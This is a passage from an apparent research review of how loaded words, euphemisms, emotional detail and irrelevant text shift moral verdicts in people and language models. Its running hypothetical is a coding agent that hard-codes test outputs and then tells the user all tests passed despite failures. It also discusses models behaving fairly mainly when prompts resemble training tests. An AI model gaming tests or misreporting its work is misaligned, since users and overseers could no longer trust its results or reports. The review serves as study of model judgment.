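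*Playing with words* also tested whether people exploit these effects. In the first of three studies, 332 people in the position of the powerless player chose which of the six wordings a dictator would see. They chose "steal" more often than chance (one in six) and "boost" less often.

Players might simply have liked the word they chose, so the next two studies offered only "steal" and "boost". In one, half of the players who chose "steal" expected the dictator to be generous, compared with a quarter of those who chose "boost". In the other, 50% of powerless players chose "steal", compared with 30.5% of dictators who could pick the wording of their own decision. Capraro and colleagues use the gap of roughly 20 percentage points to estimate how many people choose words strategically.

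The powerless players were not especially skilled at choosing words that made dictators more generous. In the first study they avoided "demand" about as much as "boost", although dictators had been roughly three times as generous under "demand". When the choice was only between "steal" and "boost", the powerless players as a group showed no significant preference for "steal". The dictators also didn't know that the other player had picked the words, and Capraro and colleagues suspect that dictators who knew might have retaliated.

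People may use loaded words because their own side rewards them for it. Walker's dissertation found that partisans considered speakers more trustworthy and moral when the speakers described a political event in the partisans' preferred terms instead of neutral ones. Describing events to Democrats and Republicans in their own side's language also increased the disagreement between them.

### Whether framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable

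Some philosophers think that framing effects undermine moral intuitions, the judgments that people make without inferring them from anything else. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that "no moral intuitions are justified noninferentially" (quoted in the lecture notes *Framing Effects*), meaning that nobody is entitled to rely on a moral intuition without a supporting argument. He reasoned that framing effects make it reasonable to assign a large probability of error to moral intuitions in general. Someone who knows this needs a reason to think that a particular intuition is an exception, and giving that reason means making an inference.

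Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that the evidence shows intuitions are not perfectly reliable, but are still reliable enough to avoid the trouble Sinnott-Armstrong claimed. Hebert (2013), in *Sinnott-Armstrong on intuitionism*, objected that the three studies Sinnott-Armstrong cited do not seem to be evidence against all moral intuitions in all circumstances, and that readers who don't see them as such evidence can still have justified intuitions. Demaree-Cotton's reply is more useful here because it depends on how large the effects are.

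A meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues (2021) covers the effect of describing options by their positive or negative outcomes, rather than the effect of loaded words. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) gives the meta-analysis's average effect on moral judgments as 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.22 means that a random person who saw the more favourable description would give a more favourable rating than a random person who saw the other one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

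Getting from an average effect to a rate of error takes another step. The dictator game illustrates the arithmetic, though its choices weren't moral intuitions. If 29.5% of a population would be generous under "steal" and 5% under "boost", at least 24.5% would choose differently depending on the word. The figure could be as high as 34.5% if no one would be generous under both. So about two-thirds to three-quarters would choose the same way under either word.

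Suppose these were verdicts on a single act. Anyone who gives opposite verdicts under the two wordings must be wrong at least once, so the average error rate across the two wordings is at least half the share of people who switch, or about 12% in this example. The actual rate could be higher, since people who give the same verdict both times may be wrong both times. This calculation assumes that the two descriptions convey the same information and that the question has one right answer. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues reject the first assumption for many framing effects, because they regard these effects as sensible responses to messages that communicate different things.

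Experiments that show each person only one wording can't measure how many people would change their verdict if they saw the other. If half of each group answered "wrong", the wording might have changed nobody's verdict, or it might have changed everybody's in directions that cancelled out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore tested four types of framing effect by giving the same people both versions. They concluded that their results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments, a much narrower claim than the one from 2008.

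### What the human results imply for models

The people in these experiments presumably understood that bribery and theft are wrong, yet wording still affected their judgments. So if wording changes a model's verdicts, that alone doesn't show that the model lacks moral understanding. An effect as large as the one in people wouldn't show that the model has moral understanding either, because the model could be reproducing a pattern from text that people wrote.

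It is more informative to test how the effect changes when a model has more details about the act. Walker's participants relied less on the wording when they knew more. Suppose a model judges an agent that hard-coded test outputs, first from a one-sentence description and then from the agent's full log and the user's instructions. If the word "cheated" made the verdict harsher by the same amount in both cases, the model would be departing from the human pattern. It would also be a bad sign if the word changed the verdict more than a serious change in the facts did.

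None of the human figures can serve as a standard for judging language models. The 24.5-point difference in the dictator game measures what people did with 50 cents, and the 0.48-point difference in severity comes from 38 people reading very short stories. A researcher would need to give people and a model the same descriptions and the same question to show that "cheated" sways the model more.

Models have one advantage over people as experimental subjects because they can read each version of a story in a separate conversation, with no memory of the other. A person who rates both versions may remember the first and try to be consistent, or guess what the experiment is about.

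## Loaded words and euphemisms in model verdicts

Few researchers have used this advantage to test loaded words. Most experiments that come close either rewrite whole passages, which usually changes more than the wording, or replace a word with one that describes a different act. They still give some idea of how models respond to wording and what mistakes a direct test would need to avoid.

### Six ways to soften a harmful act

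The nearest thing to a euphemism experiment on a model is a small dataset that one author released in 2026. It contains plain descriptions of 81 harmful acts, mostly by businesses and laboratories. In one, a construction company withholds migrant workers' passports so that they can't quit. Each description comes with six rewritten versions, based on techniques that the linguist Theo van Leeuwen identified in his work on how texts present people and actions. These invented examples apply the techniques to the coding agent:

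| Technique | "The agent wrote the five expected outputs into its function" becomes |
|---|---|
| Euphemism | "The agent aligned its function with the test" |
| Deleting the agent | "The five expected outputs ended up in the function" |
| Turning verbs into nouns | "Insertion of the five expected outputs took place" |
| Naming people by function | "The coding service wrote the five expected outputs into the client's function" |
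| Claiming necessity | "The agent had to write the five expected outputs into its function" |
| Aggregation | "A small percentage of functions contain expected outputs" |

Gemma-2-9b, a small open model from Google, judged how wrong the act was in each version. Euphemism reduced its condemnation more than any other technique. A separate test on 78 acts combined euphemism with deleting the agent and naming people by function. The effects levelled off instead of adding up.

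*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) illustrates two of the techniques with news coverage of police shootings, drawing on work by Moreno-Medina and colleagues. "Man was killed" leaves out the police, and "deadly officer-involved shooting" turns the killing into a noun and leaves it unclear who shot whom. These techniques make it harder to blame anyone in particular. They may do less to change a verdict on the act itself, since a judge can think it wrong to put cyanide in a creek without knowing who did it. That could be one reason euphemism had the largest effect.

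The author also asked the judge a yes/no question about whether the act was wrong, and reports 38% for euphemism but doesn't define the figure. It most likely means that the judge's answer changed from "wrong" to "not wrong" for 38% of the acts when a euphemism replaced the plain description. If the test covered all 81 acts, that would be about 31 of them, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27% to 49%. On this reading, the figure measures how often the answer changed, not how much less serious the acts seemed or how much of the model's condemnation came from loaded words.

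Some of those answers might have changed even if the rewrite had softened nothing. Trivial edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, though with different models and cases. A researcher would need to give the same judge neutral paraphrases of the same acts to find out how much of the 38% comes from euphemism.

### Rewrites that change the facts

A bigger problem is that many of the rewrites don't describe quite the same act. In one original, a chemical plant discharges cyanide into a creek to avoid paying for wastewater treatment. The version that removes the agent also removes the treatment fees, which gave the plant a selfish motive. In another original, a garment factory locks its doors to stop workers from leaving. The rewrite says only that exit from the "production facility" is restricted during working hours, which leaves out the locks, the workers and the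 purpose. A judge could reasonably be more lenient after either change.

Other rewrites meant to soften the description make the act sound worse by adding loaded words that the original lacked. The original description of a jewellery fraud says that a store sells treated glass beads as genuine diamonds, and one rewrite adds "to deceive purchasers". Another rewrite calls the sale of rice flour as expensive herbs a "commercial deception". These additions probably make deleting the agent and turning verbs into nouns look less effective, which helps euphemism rank as the most effective technique.

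Some of the reworded versions contain errors. In the original scenario about a dairy farm, workers take newborn calves from their mothers. In the version that names the animals by function, workers detach "lactating assets" from their "maternal sources", which wrongly describes the calves, not the mothers, as producing milk.

The techniques also overlap. The version of the passport case that deletes the construction company also replaces "quitting" with the euphemism "personnel attrition". If a version meant to test one technique already contains another, deliberately adding the second will change little. This could explain why the combined rewrites levelled off. Euphemism alone may also have already pushed many scores close to the bottom of the judge's scale.

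Stricter instructions would help. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of how models respond to consumer complaints in different writing styles, researchers told GPT-4o-mini to preserve every date, amount and allegation, including how certain the writer was, and not to "add, remove, soften or strengthen any fact". A model can fail to follow such instructions, so someone would still have to check the results. A euphemism experiment also needs a softer tone, which makes it harder to keep the facts unchanged than in a study of spelling and formality.

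In this dataset, softer descriptions made one small model condemn harmful acts less, and euphemism probably contributed. But neither the ranking of the six techniques nor the 38% figure reliably measures the effect of word choice, and the results may not hold for larger or newer models.

### Sympathetic and condemning versions of an event

*Decoded but Unused* (2026) reports much larger shifts, but it uses much longer rewrites. Its test set contains 100 fictional events from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. Each event has sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions, each 400 to 900 characters long. The researchers measured in log-odds how strongly a model favoured "Yes" over "No" when judging the actions.

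The sympathetic text raised this score by an average of 12.18 compared with the condemning text in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model trained to act as an assistant. That shift multiplies the odds of "Yes" against "No" by about 195,000. Ten instruction-tuned models from three families all shifted in the same direction, with averages from 3.60 to 17.75. Before instruction tuning, Gemma-3-4B shifted by only 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

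These figures do not measure the effect of word choice. In one pair, the narrator of the sympathetic text is a man who unleashes an army of giants on the world. He explains that other nations had agreed to exterminate his people and that he had looked for another way. The narrator of the condemning text is a refugee boy who watches the giants crush his home and family. The two texts report different facts, several of which bear on whether the attack was justified.

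One control in the study makes it less likely that emotional language explains the shifts. For ten dilemmas, the researchers kept length, register and emotional vocabulary constant across versions, and Gemma-3-4B still shifted by 10.78. Ten dilemmas are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that the content of the texts had more influence than their emotional tone.

Smaller edits have produced much smaller effects. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added self-critical language to some of their forum dilemmas and self-justifying language to others. The self-critical additions changed 10% to 12% of verdicts, and the self-justifying ones changed 9% to 11%. Trivial edits changed 7.5%, so the added language accounts for roughly 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points. This may still overstate the effect of tone, since some additions also convey new facts about the narrator.

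### When a letter changes the act

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same verdict when a small change in wording describes a very different act. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* by rewording 30 scenarios from earlier psychology studies, changing as little as one letter in each. In one scenario, they changed the reason for cutting off an elder's beard from "to shame him" to "to shave him".

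The researchers randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the originals or the reworded scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They put the same scenarios to four models, ten times each. These are some of the average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini:

| Change in the scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to "shame" → "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
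| Closed the elevator door before an elderly "neighbor" → "mosquito" could get in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Campaigned to release "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| "Took a shortcut" → "ran" on a marathon course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Set traps to kill "stray cats" → "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Copied a classmate's "answer sheet" → "notes" | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

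GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same rating to shaving a man and humiliating him, and it condemned a runner for running. But when a student copied notes instead of exam answers, its rating changed more than people's did.

The other models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B and CENTAUR, a version of that Llama model that other researchers had trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. All four models agreed almost perfectly with people about the original scenarios and much less about the reworded ones:

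| Rater | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, reworded | Correlation between own ratings of originals and reworded versions | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

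The evidence is strongest for the two GPT models. For Llama and CENTAUR, the correlation between original and reworded ratings was not significantly higher than people's after correction for multiple comparisons. In a further analysis, however, these two models responded to the rewording differently from people.

Schröder and colleagues argue that models generalise to text that looks similar, even when its meaning is different. The models may instead have taken odd phrases for typing errors and judged the more familiar story, despite instructions that surprising words were not errors. People's ratings weren't a perfect standard either. People gave 1.76 to someone who "helped a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection", which suggests that some of them read "into" as "across".

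These models are also old, and a current model may well distinguish a shave from an insult. The study would need to be repeated on frontier models before being cited as evidence about them.

The experiment still matters for measuring loaded words, because the word share compares the word effect with the act effect. Suppose that changing "wrote" to "cheated" raises a model's probability of answering "wrong" by 0.05, while replacing an instruction that forbids hard-coding with one that permits it lowers the probability by only 0.02. The word share would be 0.05 / 0.07, or about 71%, even though the word had little effect, because the model hardly responded to the facts. A researcher who finds a high word share should check that the model detected the change in the instruction.

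Schröder and colleagues also cite work by Garcia and colleagues in which changing a scenario's framing shifted models' moral judgments more than people's. The two groups' results are compatible, since a model could be too sensitive to tone while not responding enough to facts.

### Replacing a label with a puzzle

A loaded word often labels a fact that a reader could have worked out from the details. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) tested whether models treat people fairly when the models have to infer race or gender instead of reading a label such as "Hispanic woman".

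The researchers adapted 100 everyday dilemmas, each with two options, and had human annotators mark which option was better for the person described. Models answered each dilemma in three conditions. The first gave no demographic information. The second listed the race and gender of four people, A to D, and asked what should happen if a specified one of them were the person described. The third gave the same information as a logic puzzle with only one solution, using clues such as "A is not a woman" and "Exactly 2 people are Asian".

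The researchers then took dilemmas where a model had favoured the person without knowing their identity, and counted how often learning the identity turned the decision against them. On average, this happened 4.4 percentage points more often with the hardest puzzles than with the labels, while changes in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. The averages cover 13 models, because a fourteenth gave no usable answer to most of the questions.

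Misreading the puzzle doesn't explain the difference. All 13 models correctly identified race and gender for at least 91% of the people in the hardest puzzles, and restricting the analysis to correct answers didn't change the results. The models differed from each other, with GPT-4o treating people somewhat more favourably with puzzles than with labels.

Shafiei and colleagues call the pattern "performative compliance". They think a demographic label triggers careful behaviour because it resembles the fairness tests used in training, and that this behaviour fades when the label is absent. But the extra work of solving a puzzle might also disrupt a model's judgment, whatever the puzzle is about. To separate these explanations, they gave six models puzzles of the same form about favourite numbers and letters, and conveyed race and gender through first names.

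For three small models, the irrelevant puzzles reproduced 85% to 100% of the original shift, so the effort of solving a puzzle explains most of it. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, they reproduced only 19% and 33%. Shafiei and colleagues conclude that the missing label was the main cause in these larger models. This doesn't quite follow, because the version with names has no explicit label either. If a missing label were enough to cause the shift, the names should have caused it too, unless the models treat a familiar name much like a label. These models' decisions may change mainly when the person's identity is itself the answer to the puzzle.

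The wording of the question also made a large difference. On a subset of 20 dilemmas, the researchers tried three other ways of telling models to suppose that someone was the person described. Gemini 3 Flash had a net bias of 24.8 points against the person with "If individual X turns out to be", but 7.4 points in the person's favour with "Imagine you have learned". Unfavourable changes still outnumbered favourable ones in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and wording, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

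None of this shows how a model would respond to the word "cheated". "Hispanic woman" identifies a person without evaluating anything she did, and a fair judge should ignore it in most dilemmas, but whether an agent broke an instruction should affect the verdict.

The method can be applied to language models more easily than the result can. A researcher could show a model the user's instruction and the agent's log, without labelling what the agent did, and compare its verdict with the one it gives when the sentence "The agent cheated" is added. After each verdict, the researcher would ask whether the agent had broken an instruction, and keep only the cases where the model answered correctly both times. If the model condemned the violation only after reading "cheated", then recognising the violation wasn't enough to produce the condemnation. The researcher would also need to control for the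 effort of reading a long log, for example by putting an equally long log of harmless work before a short description of the act.

### Moral vocabulary in six languages

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, studied vocabulary on a much larger scale, but without changing any words. They asked 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish whether actions were permissible. They scored each scenario's moral vocabulary with a dictionary that rates how strongly words signal care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They then tested whether these scores predicted the models' verdicts, using 264,897 decisions on translated scenarios.

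The scores predicted verdicts differently depending on the language. In English, Chinese and Russian, models were more likely to permit an action when the scenario contained more wording about care and fairness, and less likely when it contained more about loyalty, authority and sanctity. In Spanish, fairness wording predicted less permissive verdicts and authority wording predicted more permissive ones. In Hindi, loyalty wording strongly predicted permission.

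Within one language, these correlations can't show whether a model is responding to the words or to the acts they describe. A scenario about nursing a sick friend will contain words about care and also describe a kind act. Permissive verdicts would therefore correlate with such words even if the model responded only to the act.

Comparing languages partly avoids this problem because the scenarios are translations of each other, so they describe roughly the same acts. If the act alone produced the correlation, fairness language shouldn't predict permission in English and condemnation in Spanish. The models may therefore respond to moral vocabulary differently in different languages. But Farid and colleagues also translated the dictionary from English, and a word that strongly signals fairness in English may have a Spanish equivalent with broader uses. Errors in the dictionary could produce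 different correlations even if the models treated the scenarios identically. The models also performed unevenly across languages, so some of the variation may come from poorer comprehension.

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) changed the evaluative words in the question instead of the description. Models judged the same stories using different pairs of contrasting terms, including one English pair with the word "incorrect". On one measure, the median correlation between patterns of judgment across stories was 0.82 when the pair of terms changed and the model stayed the same, and 0.72 when the model changed and the terms stayed the same. The choice of evaluative word in the question mattered, though somewhat less than the choice of model. Some of the difference between terms is legitimate, since an action can be incorrect without being immoral.

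### The missing experiment

A literature search in late 2026 found no experiment that directly measures how much a loaded verb changes a current frontier model's verdict. Such an experiment would replace "cheat", "deceive", "steal" or "lie" in the prompt with a neutral description and keep the facts the same. The search was not exhaustive, and a test like this might exist among studies of how models play games whose options have different names, or studies that compare "lying" with "misleading".

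Some research comes close to testing how the verb for an act affects a model's verdict. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) proposes adding and removing moral vocabulary while keeping the task the same, but does not run the experiment. It conjectures that the vocabulary would matter less to the model's internal processing than whether the prompt describes a concrete choice with someone at risk. Liga and colleagues vary evaluative wording, but in the sentence that asks for the judgment rather than in the verb.

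A researcher could start with Capraro and Vanzo's money-sharing game, giving a model their rating question with "steal", "take" and "boost" in separate conversations. The original text has been public since 2019, so a model may have learned the results along with the instructions. Changing the amounts and the story would reduce this risk. The researcher would also have to vary the order of the options, as Capraro and Vanzo did.

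The coding case needs the fuller design that crosses two wordings with two sets of facts. The neutral version of other verbs also needs careful choice. "The agent said something false" is a poor substitute for "the agent lied" because it doesn't convey that the agent knew the statement was false. "The agent told the user that all the tests had passed, although it had just read a log showing two failures" gives the reader much better grounds to infer that it knew. Both versions can include that sentence, and one can add "The agent lied to the user."

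The experiment would also have to be fairly large. Suppose adding the loaded word changes 7.5% of verdicts from "acceptable" to "wrong" and 2.5% in the other direction, a net increase of 5 percentage points in "wrong" verdicts. With one pair of descriptions per scenario, a researcher would need about 310 scenarios to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 81 scenarios, the chance would be about 30%.

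## Emotion, vivid detail and point of view

A description can appeal to emotion without using a loaded verb. A report on the agent that hard-coded its test outputs could add that the agent expressed regret, dwell on how upset the user was, or be the agent's own account. The prompt might also contain emotional text unrelated to the agent, such as an earlier message about the user's awful train journey. Researchers have tested models on changes like these more directly than on words such as "cheat".

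A good judge would ignore some emotional details and consider others. Suppose a driver dents a parked car and leaves without a note. If the judge has just read a disgusting description of an unrelated blocked drain, that shouldn't affect the verdict. But many people would blame a driver who left laughing more than one who left in a panic, even if the damage was the same. The laughter is evidence of the driver's attitude, which affects how much blame the driver deserves, though perhaps not whether it was wrong to leave. So when an emotion changes a model's verdict, we need to ask what the emotion implied about the case and whether the model was judging blame or wrongness.

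### Emotions attributed to the person acting

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotions to short descriptions of everyday conduct, such as buying a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting from a shelter. For each description, GPT-5.1 chose one positive and one negative emotion from a list of twelve and added each to a separate version with a phrase such as "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse", without giving a reason for the emotion. Seven models rated the original and both altered versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

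The main test used 4,678 situations from r/AmItheAsshole that involved norms without broad public agreement. These are the average changes from the original rating:

| Model | Positive emotion added | Negative emotion added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
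| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |

Saim and Jiang conclude that positive emotions make acts more acceptable to models and negative emotions make them less so, but only four of the seven models showed both effects. The more robust finding is that stronger models shifted less, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash moving by no more than a quarter of a point on average. Both were also stable in situations where people broadly agreed about the norm, while some smaller models shifted about as much in those situations as in contested ones.

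Remorse was the main exception among the negative emotions, because it often raised acceptability ratings. Relief, a positive emotion, often lowered them. When Saim and Jiang excluded both, negative emotions lowered the average rating in all seven models and positive emotions raised it, although by only 0.01 in Gemini 3 Flash. They excluded these two emotions because they didn't fit the pattern, so the results make it look more consistent than it is.

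It isn't obvious that a model should ignore remorse or relief. Remorse suggests that someone recognises a reason not to have done what they did, and people often forgive those who show it. Saim and Jiang suggest that relief has the opposite effect because it implies that the person expected trouble and so knew the act was questionable. If so, the models are inferring something about the person from the emotion, much as they might infer a broken rule from "cheated".

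The models had to rate whether the act was acceptable, but these inferences bear more on how much the person is to blame. Buying a puppy from a breeder doesn't become more acceptable because the buyer feels bad about it. "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy" also describes remorse during the purchase, and someone who buys a puppy despite believing it's wrong may deserve more blame than someone who sees no problem. A study could separate these possibilities by asking for separate ratings of the act and the person.

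Some of the added phrases also stated a motive. GPT-5.1 could choose from four templates, one of which began with "Out of" and the emotion. In "Out of compassion, I lied to my sister," the narrator gives compassion as the reason for the lie, not just as a feeling that accompanied it, as in "Feeling compassion, I lied to my sister." Most people consider motives relevant, so a judge could reasonably be more lenient after reading the "Out of" version. Compassion raised the models' ratings more than any other positive emotion, and this template may have contributed.

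The rating prompt is a more serious problem. It presented all three versions of a situation together, with instructions to consider how much acceptability changed "with emotions added" and to compare the altered versions with the original. This could easily imply that the emotions were supposed to make a difference, so some of the shifts in the table may reflect compliance with the prompt. Showing each version in a separate conversation would have avoided this.

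#### Whether emotions reverse moral distinctions

Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what someone deserves or may expect, arranged in groups of four. In one group, the speaker expects her boyfriend to take her to dinner. Two versions give a good reason, such as their anniversary, and two give a bad one, such as the death of his brother. All four claims in a group received the same pair of emotions. The researchers then calculated:

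gap = average rating of the reasonable claims − average rating of the unreasonable claims

If the reasonable claims average 5.5 and the unreasonable ones 3.0, the gap is 2.5. If adding an emotion changes these averages to 4.0 and 4.5, the gap becomes −0.5 and the order reverses. An emotion that shifted every rating equally would leave the gap unchanged, so a reversal requires the emotion to affect some claims more than others.

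Negative emotions reversed the order in 20% of groups for Llama 3.1 8B, the highest rate in the study, and in 3% or 4% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. These figures don't measure errors exactly, because the formula counts any change of sign as a reversal, even if the model originally rated the unreasonable claims higher and the emotion corrected this. Some groups with small gaps might also have reversed if the model had rated the same claims again.

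The paper also reports that the gap shrank in 18% to 52% of groups after positive emotions and in 30% to 58% after negative ones. Random changes to the ratings would also shrink many of the gaps, so these rates are less alarming than they seem.

#### The comparison with people

Four people rated 100 of the everyday situations, reading all three versions of each. Their ratings averaged 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 for the versions with positive emotions and 4.07 for the versions with negative emotions. Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the systematic shifts that models do.

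Four people are too few to support this. With negative emotions, their averages changed by −0.26, +0.31, +0.08 and +0.85. Most of the overall increase came from one person, without whom the average increase would be about 0.04. All four gave higher ratings when the narrator felt remorse, as many of the models did. This suggests models' treatment of remorse resembles people's, though the sample is too small to show how common the pattern is.

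### An unpleasant story before the question

An emotion is easier to call irrelevant when nobody in the case feels it. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 30 short texts and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. In one pleasant text, "you" enjoy a slow Saturday breakfast. In a neutral one, you brush out an elaborate hairstyle after a party, and in an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a train station. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from their usual duties.

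They placed the texts before cases from three collections and tested Gemma-3-4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1. They put the word "Later" between the text and the case to make it clearer that the two were unrelated.

#### Net and absolute change

Shaw and colleagues report two kinds of average change. The *net change* counts increases and decreases with opposite signs, so it measures whether an extra paragraph makes a model harsher or more lenient overall. The *absolute change* ignores direction, so it measures how much the verdicts depend on the paragraph. If the paragraph raises the probability of "wrong" from 0.40 to 0.70 in one case and lowers it from 0.70 to 0.40 in another, the average net change is zero and the average absolute change is 30 percentage points.

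The largest effects came from 500 everyday situations in Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral judgments. Models had to answer that the conduct was good, acceptable or wrong. These are the average probabilities of "wrong":

| Model | No extra text | Pleasant text | Neutral text | Unpleasant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 51.3% | 33.8% | 46.7% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2% | 47.5% | 51.7% | 75.4% |
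| Qwen3-4B | 56.2% | 34.6% | 43.1% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 47.4% | 61.2% | 86.5% |

After an unpleasant text, Gemma-3-4B's average probability of "wrong" rose by 48 points to 99.7% across 500 varied situations. The net and absolute changes were almost identical, so the probability rose in nearly every situation where it changed much. The average probability of "good" fell from 27.6% to below 0.1%. The model had almost stopped distinguishing between acts, so its condemnation of any one of them would tell us little about that act.

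Adding neutral text about topics such as hair lowered Gemma-3-4B's average probability of "wrong" by less than 5 points, but the absolute change was 29 points. The model became much harsher about some situations and much more lenient about others. Part of that change may have come from the answer format, because Shaw and colleagues assigned the three verdicts to letters at random and models can favour particular letters.

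Any extra text can change verdicts, so the effect of unpleasant text is best estimated by comparing it with neutral text. The probability of a "wrong" verdict was 53 points higher with unpleasant text than with neutral text for Gemma-3-4B, and 25 points higher for GPT-4.1, so the effect was not confined to very small models.

A model may sometimes have judged the event in the extra text instead of the situation it was asked about. The extra text came first, in the system prompt, where developers normally put general instructions, and the situation followed in the user's message. After reading about a drunk man grabbing someone's sleeve, a model might have answered "wrong" about him. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since all ten unpleasant texts made the models harsher on average, and Shaw and colleagues mention that such a text might describe only a foul smell, which would give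 the model no other conduct to judge. They could have checked by asking the models to name the conduct they were judging.

#### Choosing an action

Each scenario in the second collection, MoralChoice, pairs two actions with the question "Which of the following would you do?" In 687 of the scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as helping a hit-and-run victim instead of ignoring them. Llama 3.2 3B chose the better action with an average probability of 96% without extra text and 66% after an unpleasant text.

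Most of that 30-point drop occurred whatever the text was about. Neutral texts lowered the probability to 75% and pleasant ones to 74%, so unpleasantness added about 9 points. The other three models barely changed. GPT-4.1's probability of choosing the better action fell only from 100.0% to 98.6% after an unpleasant text.

The texts in this test may also be more relevant than they seem. They describe what happened to "you", and the question asks what "you" would do. Someone who has just been harassed may be less likely to help a stranger, so a model that predicts behaviour has a reason to take the story into account. In one reasoning trace, Qwen3-4B considered whether the user's earlier experience with a roommate had put the user in a bad mood. Mood is a sensible basis for predicting what someone will do, though a poor one for deciding what is right. The Norm Bank results don't have this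 problem because the models were judging other people's conduct.

Shaw and colleagues also told the models to ignore morally irrelevant context. This didn't consistently help, and Gemma-3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B became slightly more sensitive to it. Turning on reasoning made no real difference for Qwen3-4B. Larger Qwen models were more stable, but the 27-billion-parameter Gemma changed more after unpleasant texts than the 4-billion-parameter one. Unpleasant images, such as pictures of garbage, had weaker effects in the same direction on the three models tested.

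#### Longer stories

The third collection contained 250 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, which were much longer than the other cases. Unpleasant texts no longer made the models consistently harsher. The average probability that the narrator alone was at fault fell from 55% to 37% in Qwen3-4B, rose from 8% to 12% in GPT-4.1, and stayed at about 39% in Llama 3.2 3B. The increase in GPT-4.1 was not statistically significant.

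Irrelevant text still affected the models' judgments of the longer stories. Qwen3-4B's probability of blaming the narrator had an absolute change of 28 points after an unpleasant text. But the effect no longer had a consistent direction across models, so subtracting a fixed amount of harshness would not correct the verdicts. The correction would have to differ by model and by type of case.

### Vivid detail about the harm

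Vivid detail is harder to separate from the facts than an unrelated story is. Instead of writing that the agent's faulty function "caused problems for customers", a report's writer could describe a customer sobbing at a bank counter. The second version is more moving, but it also gives information about how serious the harm was. To test vividness alone, a researcher would need a vivid description and a plain one that lead readers to infer the same amount of harm.

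Sauter and Schirmer come closest to such a test with versions of their dilemmas that add emotional details, such as the screams of hostages who can be saved only by killing the leader of the gang that took them. They made 138 emotional versions and gave them to 22 models, along with the originals. They also made 269 versions that spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, and 178 in which the people in danger were close to the person deciding.

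Nearly all the models became more willing to break the moral rule in all three kinds of version. Most of the average shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points. Across models, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect, followed by emotional detail and then personal closeness. The shifts were about as large in models that normally followed the rules strictly as in models that didn't. Newer versions of the open models Llama and DeepSeek were more sensitive than older ones, while newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less sensitive.

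The judge learns from the screams that the hostages are alive and terrified, which someone deciding whether to kill the leader could reasonably take into account. The study therefore can't isolate the effect of vivid language. It shows that models respond to descriptions of suffering, which isn't necessarily a fault.

The emotional detail also always described suffering that breaking the rule would relieve. Sauter and Schirmer cite work by Bartels in which vivid descriptions of direct harm made people less willing to cause it, and work by Doerflinger and Gollwitzer in which emphasising the victims' suffering made people more willing to act to relieve it. So vivid detail may shift verdicts towards whichever side it describes. A balanced experiment would also include a version in which the gang's leader begs for his life.

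Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had no control for irrelevant changes. Shaw and colleagues' results partly make up for this, because both studies used ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice. When Shaw and colleagues put neutral texts before those scenarios, average choices moved by less than 6 points and not always in the same direction. Added text alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why almost all of Sauter and Schirmer's 22 models moved towards breaking the rule.

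#### What people did with the same dilemmas

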